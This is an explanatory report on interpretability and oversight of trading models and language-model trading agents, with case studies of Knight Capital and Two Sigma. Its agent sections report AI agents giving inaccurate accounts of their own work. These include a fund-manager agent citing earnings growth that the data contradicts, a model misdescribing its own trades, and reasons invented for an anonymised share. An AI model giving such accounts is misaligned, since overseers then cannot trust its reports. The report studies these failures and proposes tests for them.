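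Even a well-controlled effect on the next message may fade over later messages. Mohl and colleagues had the steered model generate 50 messages and ran them through a program that matches orders as an exchange does. Steering towards more volume raised the median number of shares traded from 25 to 187. Steering towards selling produced more selling but did not clearly move the price, and steering towards buying had no clear effect on the order flow. Steering towards volatility did not make prices more volatile than the null directions did, so a desk could not use this method to get artificial data for a turbulent market from this model.

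### A weak forecast of the next price

The state tracked recent buying pressure well but contained little information about where the price would go. A probe for the change in the midpoint over the next 25 messages had an *R*² of about 0.04. The same kind of formula applied to the visible order book scored 0.036, so a desk would gain almost nothing by using the state instead. If the midpoint usually moves by one cent over 25 messages, a typical forecast is a move of only 0.2 cents. As with Naviglio and Lillo's network, that would not cover the cost of buying at the best offer.

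When the price moved within 25 messages, the probe predicted the direction correctly 61.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for predictions from the visible book. The test excluded every window in which the price did not move, and a trader cannot identify those windows in advance.

The state did slightly better at forecasting future order-flow imbalance across the five best prices, explaining up to 5% of its variance, compared with 1.3% for the book. Such forecasts might help a desk time parts of a large order, but the researchers did not test this.

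### Features that nobody chose in advance

A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidates. It expands the network's internal numbers into a much longer list, sets nearly all of that list to zero, and rebuilds the original numbers from the few entries that remain. Ideally, each entry, known as a feature, responds to one recognisable thing.

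According to *TSAE* (2026), this technique is still underexplored for time series. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) applied it to the largest version of Chronos, turning 1,024 internal numbers into 8,192 features at each of six points in the network. An automatic procedure could not label 82.8% of the features. Removing 64 features together improved the forecasts in the layer with the most labelled features, but made them much worse in a middle layer with far fewer labels. The easiest features to label may therefore not be the ones that matter most.

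Mishra also removed 392 features one at a time. Every removal increased the error, which Mishra takes as proof that the model uses all of them. But 200 of these removals, all in one layer, increased the error by almost exactly the same amount. It is more likely that most of this increase came from replacing the model's internal numbers with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which would increase the error whichever feature was removed. The tests also used a standard forecasting benchmark, not market prices.

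*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for controls most clearly. The researchers trained a network related to the Oxford model on about 21 years of daily data for large US shares. In an earlier version of the paper, features from a sparse autoencoder identified rising, falling and sideways markets perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. But the researchers had defined those three conditions partly from variables that were also inputs to the network, and an extra training task had taught the network the labels directly.

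Without the extra task and the overlapping inputs, the score was 0.398, compared with 0.364 for an untrained network and 0.435 for a simple regression on the raw inputs. The perfect result had held up in tests on the 2008 crisis and the pandemic because the same leak affected every period. Roy and colleagues withdrew all five of their original findings. A model validator who receives a similar report can ask whether the labels were calculated from the inputs and how well an untrained network scores.

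Work with sparse autoencoders is more advanced for language models that read financial text than for order-book models. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) uses them to forecast earnings surprises from conference-call transcripts. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) assigned 7,278 features of one language model to 46 economic topics. They asked the model to choose between two projects with equal risk but different value, a choice that risk aversion should not affect. The model kept choosing the more valuable project when they strengthened a risk-aversion feature directly, but eventually chose the less valuable one when they told it to be more and more risk-averse. These instructions also changed features for unrelated topics.

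### What a desk could do with an internal measurement

A firm can calculate order-flow imbalance exactly from its own data, so it does not need a probe to measure it, but comparing the probe's estimate with the exact figure could still be useful. Suppose the probe explains 59% of the variation in the imbalance in January but only 20% in one week of March. The model's state may have stopped tracking the order flow, or trading may have come in unusual bursts. Either would be a reason to trade smaller amounts while the quants investigate. Because the firm would know the imbalance at once, it could notice the drop without waiting for forecasts to fail, although nobody has yet shown that such a drop comes before losses.

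Steering could help test a builder's claims about a model. If a quant claims that the network buys because buying pressure is high, a risk manager could ask for the steering results alongside those for the null directions. Changing the inputs is simpler when there are only a few, but with a model that takes in 500 messages, the quant would have to rewrite many of them and keep them consistent with one another.

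The Oxford model is much simpler than a trading system. It predicts messages and has no positions, trading costs or profit target. It is also small compared with TradeFM, another model of order flow, which Acero says has 524 million parameters and was trained on data from more than 9,000 shares. A trading firm's network may also use futures prices or news, and other traders will react to its orders, which they could not do in the replay. Each time the firm retrains the network, the quants would have to check whether the old probes and steering directions still work.

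A risk manager without access to a model's internal numbers can still ask what the training data covered. Acero trained models on the same amount of simulated data but varied the number of market regimes (simulator settings) it came from. The model trained on one regime failed in new ones, with a prediction loss of 3.57, while the model trained on 256 regimes reached 1.34, about as good as training with a new regime every time. Regimes in real markets are harder to count, but four years of messages from a mostly calm market may prepare a network for fewer conditions than the amount of data suggests.

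## Trading agents that state their reasons in words

Mohl and colleagues had to build probes to learn what their order-book model encoded. A trading program built from language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can instead print a reason in plain English with every trade. Anyone on the desk can read that reason, but it may have little to do with what produced the trade.

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a program of this kind modelled on a small investment firm. Each staff member is an agent, a language model with an assigned role and access to tools such as a news search. Four analysts report on a company's accounts, the news, social media and price charts. A bullish and a bearish researcher debate the reports, and a trader proposes a trade. Three risk agents (aggressive, neutral and conservative) discuss the proposal before a fund manager decides. One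 prediction takes 11 calls to a language model and more than 20 to other tools, so the design suits daily decisions rather than decisions every thirty seconds.

Xiao and colleagues claim that TradingAgents is much more explainable than other deep learning models for trading because its agents record their reasoning and the tools they used. They say this lets traders "understand and debug the system". The paper does not test this claim on traders, but it prints the log of one decision, which anyone can check.

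### The decision to buy Apple

The log covers Apple shares on 19 November 2024.

| Agent | Main points |
|---|---|
| Chart analyst | Overbought early in the month, bullish overall |
| News analyst | A new smart home device, tension between the US and China |
| Social media analyst | No significant Reddit posts, mostly positive sentiment scores |
| Accounts analyst | High margins, a price 38 times earnings, executives selling shares, quarterly earnings per share down 34% on the year before |
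| Bullish researcher | The new device, high margins, positive sentiment |
| Bearish researcher | The high share price, China, the executives' sales |
| Risk agents | Buy now (aggressive), wait for a better price (conservative), buy gradually (neutral) |
| Fund manager | Buy |

The fund manager agent's first reason was Apple's "consistent earnings growth", which is hard to reconcile with a 34% fall in earnings. The fall may have had a harmless cause, such as a one-off charge, but neither the two researchers nor the risk agents mentioned it. The phrase may have come from the trader's plan, which the paper omits from the printed log.

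The manager also cited positive sentiment. Each day's sentiment score came from between one and five items, and the most positive score, on 15 November, came from two. The aggressive risk agent cited that day as a peak in "positive social media sentiment".

The log keeps the earlier reports, so a reader can trace both reasons back to weak evidence. A network that outputs only a price forecast produces no such reports to check.

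### A fault in the price indicators

The log also contains a fault that the agents missed. The relative strength index compares recent price rises with recent falls on a scale from 0 to 100, usually over 14 days. Traders call a share with a high index "overbought", meaning it has risen so fast that it may fall back. The log gives Apple an index of 100 on 5 November. But the data began on 4 November, so the index was based on a single price rise, which always gives 100.

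The commodity channel index, which measures how far the price is from its recent average, had the same problem. Its formula is

(*P* − *M*) / (0.015 × *D*),

where *P* is the latest price, *M* is the average price and *D* is the average distance of the prices from *M*. With two days of data, the latest price is exactly *D* away from the average, so after a rise the index must be 1/0.015, or 66.67. With four days, of which only the latest is above the average, it must be 2/0.015, or 133.33. The log gives 66.67 for 5 November and 133.33 for 7 November, the fourth trading day in the data. The program had almost certainly calculated both indicators from a handful of days.

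The chart analyst took these values as signs of strong upward movement. The aggressive risk agent then cited the overbought readings as a reason to buy, and the conservative one cited them as a reason to wait. Those readings were partly the result of the program loading too little data. Someone who knows the formulas could find the fault from the log and fix it, which supports the claim about debugging, but a manager who read only the final reasons would have had no cause to look for it.

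### Three months of returns

Xiao and colleagues simulated the program's trading from 1 January to 29 March 2024 and compared the results with those of buying and holding the share and of four rules based on price charts.

| Share | TradingAgents | Buy and hold | Sharpe ratio of TradingAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 26.6% | −5.2% | 8.21 |
| Alphabet | 24.4% | 7.8% | 6.39 |
| Amazon | 23.2% | 17.1% | 5.60 |

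These returns are too good to take at face value. Xiao and colleagues describe a Sharpe ratio above 3 as excellent and acknowledge that 8.21 is higher than they expected. They checked the sequence of trades and attributed the result to the strategy having few setbacks during the test period. They limited the test to three months because of the cost of running the agents.

The paper names Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among the shares in the simulation but gives no results for them, and it doesn't mention trading costs. Its annual returns are also wrong by its own formula. A gain of 26.62% in a quarter compounds to about 157% a year, not the 30.5% reported. This error doesn't change the three-month figures, but it makes them harder to rely on.

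The agents received only data available up to each trading day. This limits what the program looks up, but not what the language models learned about a company during training.

### Faithful to the evidence or to the cause

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that unfaithful reasoning can lead people in finance and other high-stakes fields to overestimate how well they can interpret a model.

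Researchers also call a reason faithful if it matches the evidence, whether or not it matches what produced the answer. This standard is easier to check but proves less. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports faithfulness of 90–99% in this sense. Its agents still made wrong decisions, mostly because they read the evidence correctly but drew conclusions it didn't support.

In TradingAgents, what the agents write influences the decision, because each agent receives text that other agents have written. If the accounts analyst had put the 34% fall in its conclusion, the manager might have decided differently. But a neural network turns all that text into the word "buy", and the manager's four listed reasons may not describe how it does so.

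Experiments can help test whether an agent's stated reasons affect its actions. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) proposes removing the evidence an explanation cites and measuring whether the predicted action changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns everything after it.

A firm could do this with the Apple decision by deleting the sentiment scores and running the program again. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the firm would need many runs. If the manager agent buys in 45 of 50 runs with the scores and 44 of 50 without them, sentiment probably made little difference, whatever the stated reasons. If it buys in only 20 of 50 without them, sentiment mattered. The firm should also remove reasons in groups, because any one of several good reasons may be enough for the agent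 to buy.

Models do not seem to need written reasoning for some tasks. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) compared models that classified financial statements as positive, negative or neutral, and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. The best results came from GPT-4o when it was not asked to reason step by step. If a model can reach the same answer without writing out its reasoning, a reader has less reason to assume that the written reasoning produced the answer.

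### Stated effects and measured effects

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, compared language models' descriptions of their own behaviour with measurements of it. Several of the researchers work at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund. The team asked four small open models to predict which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which borrowers would repay, and which Hong Kong finance staff would let their licences expire.

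They used Shapley values to test whether a higher value of each input tended to raise a model's estimate, lower it or do neither. They then asked the same model whether each input would have a positive, negative or neutral impact. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the Shapley results, averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | Answer only | Answer with a short explanation |
|---|---|---|
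| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing would give 33%. Each model answered for 47 inputs, so the standard error is about seven percentage points. Only Gemma did clearly better than guessing. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the inputs' names. A word such as "profit" suggests a direction, regardless of how the model uses the number. They recommend replacing the names with neutral labels to reduce this.

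The models were much smaller than the best ones available in 2026 and predicted poorly. The researchers also asked the models about each input in general, not about the reasons for a particular decision. Shapley values have their own weaknesses too. The results are still a good reason for a firm to measure what its model responds to instead of relying on the model's own explanation.

### Hiding the company's name

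Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested whether memories of a company affect a language model's trades. Their agents traded the 300 shares in a major Chinese index and received prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from these, but no news or company accounts. In some runs the researchers replaced the share codes with labels such as "asset_0006" and the dates with day numbers.

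When the model was given the real stock codes, its reasons included facts that were not in the data. It bought Kweichow Moutai partly because it considered the company a "liquor leader", and it described another company as a leader in semiconductor manufacturing. When the codes and dates were hidden, its reasons for similar trades referred only to returns, volatility and losses.

In another version the model received no prices, only the share codes and the state of its account. It traded when the codes were real and stayed in cash when they were hidden. Real codes alone were enough to make it trade, so a stated reason that mentions a famous brand may be fairly faithful. Such a reason is still a poor basis for trusting a backtest, because the model may remember how the company's shares performed.

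Hiding the codes but leaving the real dates produced stranger reasons. The model's stated reason for buying one anonymous share was that "fundamental support remains strong", although it had no information about the business and no way to identify it. A reviewer who saw that sentence next to a real company name might well have accepted it.

Zhu and colleagues ran the full comparison on only one model, Step-3.5-Flash, but they tested ten models with codes and dates hidden. From January 2024 to April 2026, five of the ten beat the index, which rose 36.9%. After removing the effects of the overall market and of broad styles such as buying recent winners, the researchers found that only one model's choice of shares had added to its return, by 0.2 percentage points. Three months of high returns on three famous companies, as in the TradingAgents test, are therefore weak evidence of skill.

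A firm could easily copy the masking test by running the Apple decision again with the company's name replaced throughout and checking whether the agents still buy. Masking works best with numerical data, because a news story about a smart home device may identify Apple without naming it.

### Checking reasons against the record

A firm can also check whether each reason is true and complete, without finding out what caused the trade. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 language models that traded ten Chinese technology shares in simulated accounts. Each model made three decisions a day from 2 March to 30 June 2026, for a total of 3,198 decisions across all the models.

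The researchers compared each report with the orders, the account, and the news and company announcements available at the time. They listed the important facts in this material before checking which ones the model had addressed. They counted each omitted fact as a gap, along with each claim they could not verify.

Models traded at 1,070 decision points, and 73% of these had at least one gap. Gaps in the evidence were the most common kind, affecting 67% of the points. Qwen3 235B also made a more basic error, describing its own trades incorrectly at a quarter of its trading points. GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, made no such mistakes when the researchers ran it on the same period, but 41 of its 96 trades still had gaps in the evidence. The Apple log would probably fail this check too, because the decision did not account for the fall in earnings.

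These problems were not visible in the agents' profits. Claude Opus 4.5 made 10.8%, the best return in the main test, but had gaps in its evidence at 68% of its trading points. When Liu and colleagues replayed the accounts without the trades that had gaps, the average return rose by 8.9 percentage points. Removing equal numbers of purchases and sales at random raised it by about 5.3 points, and the difference could have been chance. The improvement in return relative to risk was harder to explain by chance. A gap is a good reason to review a trade, but this test does not establish that the trade will lose money.

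Better records make such checks easier. The agents in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) have to number their claims, cite evidence for them and state what evidence would change their conclusions. A reviewer could supply that evidence and see whether the decision changes. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets that stores its own probability next to the one implied by the market price, the same comparison that the merger traders made. The agent saves these records as it works, so nobody has to reconstruct its reasons after a loss.

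### Trust, reliance and correct reliance

Even a faithful reason is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Trust is a person's belief that a system is competent and well meant, and reliance is how often the person follows it. Correct reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. For example, a portfolio manager who reviews 60 good recommendations and 40 bad ones would follow the 60 and reject the 40.

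| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations followed | 42 | 54 |
| Bad recommendations followed | 20 | 32 |
| Total followed | 62 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 62 |

Because of the reasons, the manager follows 24 more recommendations, half of them good and half bad. Reliance rises by more than a third, but the number of correct decisions stays the same. A survey might even show a large increase in the manager's trust.

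In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see a simple model's formula were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at catching its large errors. The formula described the model exactly, and a trading agent's persuasive written reasons may not, so there is little reason to expect those reasons to help people catch more errors.

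The style of the text may also affect how people judge the advice. TradingAgents' bullish researcher begins, "Alright, let's dive into why Apple is a solid investment opportunity", as a colleague might. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied human-like design in a financial advice system with 1,256 participants. People who found the system more human-like tended to trust it more and to see less risk in following its advice. Among participants with little financial knowledge, greater trust in the system's competence reduced the risk they saw. Participants who knew more about finance saw more risk when the system seemed more human.

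The study is directly relevant to financial advice, but it is about trust and perceived risk, so it cannot show whether human-like design led anyone to follow bad recommendations. Reani and colleagues varied the design, but they also used each participant's own impression of how human the system seemed. People who are quick to trust may also be quick to see a machine as human, which would produce some of the same pattern.

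A firm could measure correct reliance by planting errors. It might take 40 logs like the one for Apple, change an important figure in 20 of them, and ask its staff which trades they would block. Half the staff would see the data with the agents' reasons, and the other half would see only the data. If the first group caught fewer of the errors, the reasons would be doing harm. The firm would know within a day, whereas judging staff by their profits could take years.

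### Language models at trading firms

Man Group's AlphaGPT system instead uses language models to write trading code for people to check. The code is the trading rule itself, so unlike a written reason, it cannot differ from what produces the trades. AlphaGPT must also give an economic reason before the backtest. That reason may still be wrong, but it was not made up to fit good results.

Other companies let language models make the trading decisions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites the broker Robinhood's count of more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. It also reviews 15 academic designs for such agents, seven of which had published code. None of the seven enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an order to sell once the price falls to a set level) outside the language model.

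In the Apple log, the neutral risk agent suggested stop-loss orders, and the fund manager agent cited them as one reason to accept the risks. A stop-loss order offers no protection until it is placed. An order set 5% below Apple's last closing price of $228.02 would trigger a sale if the price fell to $216.62, and ordinary software can place it regardless of what the agents write next.

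## Failures of control at Knight Capital and Two Sigma

On 1 August 2012, the order system of Knight Capital, an American broker, ran out of control and cost the firm more than $460 million. Ordinary software could have limited the damage. In 2023, the New York investment firm Two Sigma dealt with a researcher who had changed the settings of live trading models without approval. No public evidence links either failure to a neural network that nobody could explain, so the cases help show how much can go wrong in automated trading for other reasons.

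### Old code on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. A Knight router called SMARS split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the sequence of events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

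In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" would run the new function on servers that had the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server that didn't.

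Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it when a parent order was filled. If a parent order was for 1,000 shares and each child order bought 100, the counter would end the process after ten purchases. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed.

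On 1 August the other seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not pass this to the router. From 212 parent orders, Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its trading moved prices. In 37 of these stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

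Knight built up its positions in 45 minutes and ultimately lost $460 million on them. People often say, incorrectly, that it lost the $460 million in those 45 minutes.

### Warnings that reached people but stopped nothing

The first warnings came almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

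At the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

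A rough estimate of how much an automatic limit would have saved Knight assumes that its positions grew steadily to $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together, and that it lost the same seven cents on each dollar of position.

| Limit on total position | Time until the limit stops trading | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Less than a second | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
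| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

A firm of Knight's size would probably have found a $2 million limit too tight for everyday business, but even the loosest limit in the table would have prevented about 85% of the loss. The savings might have been larger, since smaller positions would have moved prices less.

Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that the SEC noted was missing. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next purchase must be a mistake, whatever caused it. Knight had an automatic shutdown triggered by losses for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but nothing comparable for the router.

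### A repair based on the wrong explanation

While the router kept trading, Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because orders carrying the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's staff understandably but wrongly blamed the new code, because the trouble had begun on the day it went into use. People had written every rule in the router, and someone with enough time could have worked out from the code why it sent each order. But nine years after Knight stopped using Power Peg, being able to read the code was of little help to staff who had only minutes to find the fault and did not know which part to read.

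The trader at ATD whose program doubled its holdings pressed the red button before finding the misplaced plus sign. Knight's staff had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. If they had disconnected the router before looking for the cause, a wrong theory would only have delayed the repair.

Attribution methods would not have helped at Knight, because the router did not make the kind of forecast they explain. Tighter access rights would not have helped much, since the technician was supposed to install the code. A record of which version was on each server would have been far more useful. An automatic comparison before the market opened could have shown that the eighth server was different, and during the crisis staff could have used the same record to find it quickly. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. A stop would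 have limited the loss even if nobody had foreseen the fault, though it could not have prevented the faulty installation.

Knight settled the SEC's charges for $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connections to exchanges. By then Knight's parent company had merged with a rival, GETCO.

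### Normal accidents and high reliability

Min and Borch used interviews and fieldwork at an algorithmic trading firm, and combined Perrow's theory of normal accidents with research on high-reliability organisations. Researchers in that field study what staff do differently in places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which have few accidents despite their complex interactions and tight coupling. Min and Borch argue that trading firms can reduce some of the risk by adopting the same habits.

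The failure at Knight fits Perrow's theory well, because it resulted from several harmless-looking decisions made over nine years. If the new code had used a new flag, the old code on the eighth server would have stayed dormant. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have stopped when each order was complete. The technician who missed a server could hardly have guessed that a change made in 2005 would make the omission matter. Knight was making 1,500 trades a second, so the staff had almost no time to work out how the faults interacted.

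But Knight was more to blame than Perrow's view that such failures are bound to happen would suggest. High-reliability researchers pay close attention to small failures, because these can reveal weaknesses before a large one does, and Knight had recently had one. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept generating quotes from test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could send orders by mistake, or what would stop them if they did.

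Knight had reviewed its controls before the market access rule took effect, but this review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which cannot reveal missing ones. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate after receiving assurances from eight senior employees, all of whom believed that Knight complied. Each person passed on a conclusion that the next had to trust, which is the problem March and Simon described.

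High-reliability organisations also tend to give authority to whoever can see the danger. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew can call off a landing. A trading firm could similarly let its technicians shut down an order router, but they would do so only if a false alarm did not damage their careers.

The comparison with aircraft carriers is imperfect because a navy does not lose business to competitors that skip safety checks. ATD removed its risk controls to gain speed, and any firm that competes on microseconds is tempted to do the same. Firms may therefore need outside pressure to keep checks that cost them money whenever nothing goes wrong.

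### Changes to live models at Two Sigma

In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Two Sigma over weak control of its models. The SEC found that staff knew by March 2019 that employees could change settings used by the live models, but that the firm did not fix the problem until August 2023. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the researcher, Jian Wu, secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. If the dates are right, Two Sigma's staff had known of the weakness for more than two and a half years before he began. The SEC alleges that Wu presented the models' forecasts as original, although his changes made them largely reproduce the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. It estimates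 that certain clients were harmed by at least $165 million, which Two Sigma has repaid.

Federal prosecutors announced criminal charges on the same day, 11 September 2025. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu got his models approved and then secretly changed them after release. He also allegedly tested them on data that gave a misleading picture of how they would perform and, after the firm caught him, made more changes to hide the earlier ones. Two Sigma fired him in 2024.

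Wu faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and each count carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and he appears not to have been arrested or tried as of early October 2026. The allegations remain unproven.

In a December 2023 filing, Wu blamed the firm's weak controls and said that colleagues commonly changed models without approval, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the SEC's findings against Two Sigma support his claim about weak controls. Even if his claim about colleagues is also true, it would not answer the allegation that he used misleading tests.

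### Why a copied forecast matters

A copy of a good model will have a good record, so its builder may seem to have discovered something new. But the firm gains nothing from paying for the same forecast twice, and it may take more risk than it realises.

Suppose two trading models have unrelated returns, each with a volatility of 10% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If a firm divides its money equally between them, the combined volatility is 7.1% and the Sharpe ratio is 0.71. If the second model copies the first without the firm's knowledge, the combined volatility is 10% and the Sharpe ratio is 0.5. A firm that still assumed the models were unrelated would be taking about 40% more risk than it intended. This example is much simpler than Two Sigma's arrangement, but it shows how copying could lead the firm to trade for clients in amounts and concentrations that differed from its intended strategies,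 which the SEC alleges it did.

Explaining the predictions might have exposed the copying, but only if someone had examined the live models. Even a careful explanation prepared for the approval process would have described a version that was no longer trading. A reviewer who asked Wu to explain the models' good results would have been relying on the person now accused of misleading the firm.

Restricting access rights would have addressed the problem more directly. If researchers could only propose changes and someone else had to put them into the live system, Wu could not have altered an approved model alone. Two Sigma would still have needed to check the test data independently, because an approver relying on misleading tests might have accepted a bad change.

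A record of changes that Wu could not edit would also have helped. A program could compare each model's live settings with the approved ones every night and report any difference to someone outside the research team. A quant who can edit the record can hide changes to the model, and prosecutors say that Wu tried to hide his tampering.

An ordinary emergency stop would probably have helped little at Two Sigma. Knight's position grew so quickly that anyone watching could see a fault, but a model that copies a successful one may trade normally and make money. A better stop would block any model whose settings differ from those of the approved version, whether or not it is losing money.

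It is unclear why Two Sigma took more than four years to fix a known weakness. Its founders were in conflict for part of that time, according to *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. John Overdeck ran the researchers who designed the models, David Siegel ran the engineers who built the systems behind them, and the firm's original agreement required the two men to agree on most decisions. In 2023 the firm told the SEC that their relationship was a material risk. The report does not connect the dispute to the delay, but a repair that restricted researchers' access to the engineers' systems might well have stalled between the two groups.

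### Ignorance as a way of organising a firm

Some trading firms make it hard for colleagues to notice one another's mistakes. *Organizational ignorance* (2016), an ethnographic study of high-frequency trading by the sociologist Ann-Christina Lange, describes how firms keep their traders ignorant of one another's strategies. Lange treats this ignorance as part of how the firms work rather than as a failing.

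The firms have good commercial reasons to keep traders apart. A trader who knows only one strategy can take only that one to a competitor. Separation may also keep traders' strategies different, which is why International Securities separated its statistical arbitrage traders.

Secrecy prevents traders from recognising a copy of their own work. At International Securities, Max could ask colleagues what a merger spread meant because they were allowed to discuss it. In a firm like those Lange studied, a quant might never see the forecasts of the person at the next desk. The public documents do not show how much Two Sigma's researchers knew about one another's models, so it would be wrong to blame organisational ignorance for that case. But a firm that chooses secrecy needs someone else to review its strategies together.

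A risk manager can check for copied models without seeing anyone's code, by calculating the correlation between each pair of models' live forecasts every day. With 20 models, there are 190 pairs. A correlation that rises from 0.2 to 0.95 deserves an explanation, and the firm can ask for one without telling either researcher how the other's model works. The check would miss a copy disguised with enough random noise, though the noise would also make the copy's forecasts worse.

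The firms Lange studied created ignorance on purpose, whereas ignorance at Knight probably built up through neglect. The remedies also differ. A risk manager can compare secret strategies from the outside, but nobody at Knight could have asked whether Power Peg was safe until someone knew it still existed.

### Contracts, bonuses and machines

Borch's interview study of knowledge risk also examines principal-agent problems, which arise when one party (the principal) hands decisions to another (the agent) who may want something different and usually knows more about the work. A fund that employs a quant is a principal. It can try to align the quant's interests with its own by paying bonuses for good results and threatening dismissal for misconduct.

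Borch claims that contracts and bonuses cannot discipline a second-generation trading system, which develops its own rules through training. Such a system does not want money and has no job to lose. With a first-generation system, the firm can at least reward or punish the people who wrote the rules, but with a second-generation system, the firm may have nobody to hold responsible for a particular rule.

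This is hard to dispute as a statement about the machine. The training objective works partly like a bonus, since it determines which results the system learns to produce, and either can cause trouble if badly designed. For example, training a system to maximise profit with no penalty for risk may teach it to take enormous positions. But the firm has more control over the system than over an employee, because it can rewrite the objective, retrain the system or switch it off without negotiating.

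The Two Sigma case complicates the other half of the comparison, the idea that such incentives do discipline people. The alleged wrongdoer was an employee, accused of using the models to commit fraud. His pay rose from $385,000 in 2018 to $23.5 million in 2022, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). If the charges are true, the bonus gave him a reason to deceive the firm.

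A bonus encourages honest work only if the firm can tell real results from false ones. Suppose a quant can gain $20 million by tampering with a model, but will lose the gain and $20 million of future pay if caught. On average, the quant gains $16 million by tampering if the chance of being caught is 10%, and loses $16 million if it is 90%. The contract is the same in both cases, so the quant's incentive depends on how well the firm checks its models.

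The alleged fraud at Two Sigma shows that a firm needs much the same protection whether an employee alters a model or the model changes itself. It needs independent tests, restricted access and someone who compares what is running with what the firm approved. One case cannot show that contracts and bonuses generally fail, because quants who stay honest because of them are not indicted. It also does not refute Borch, since his claim is about systems that make their own rules and nothing made public suggests that Two Sigma's models changed themselves.

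A second-generation system also does not change the quant's incentives. The firm delegates to the quant, who delegates some decisions to the model, and an opaque model could give a dishonest quant an excuse. If its forecasts suddenly resembled those of a colleague's model, the quant could say that it had learned the same pattern during retraining, and an attribution might not show whether this was true. A secure log could show that nobody had retrained the model that week and that someone had changed one of its settings at a particular time.

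## What supervisors require firms to explain, test and stop

US bank supervisors were asking for independent checks on models long before the SEC looked into Two Sigma's. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. It made "effective challenge" a standard term in banking, meaning critical review of a model by informed, independent people with enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026.

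### The American guidance before and after April 2026

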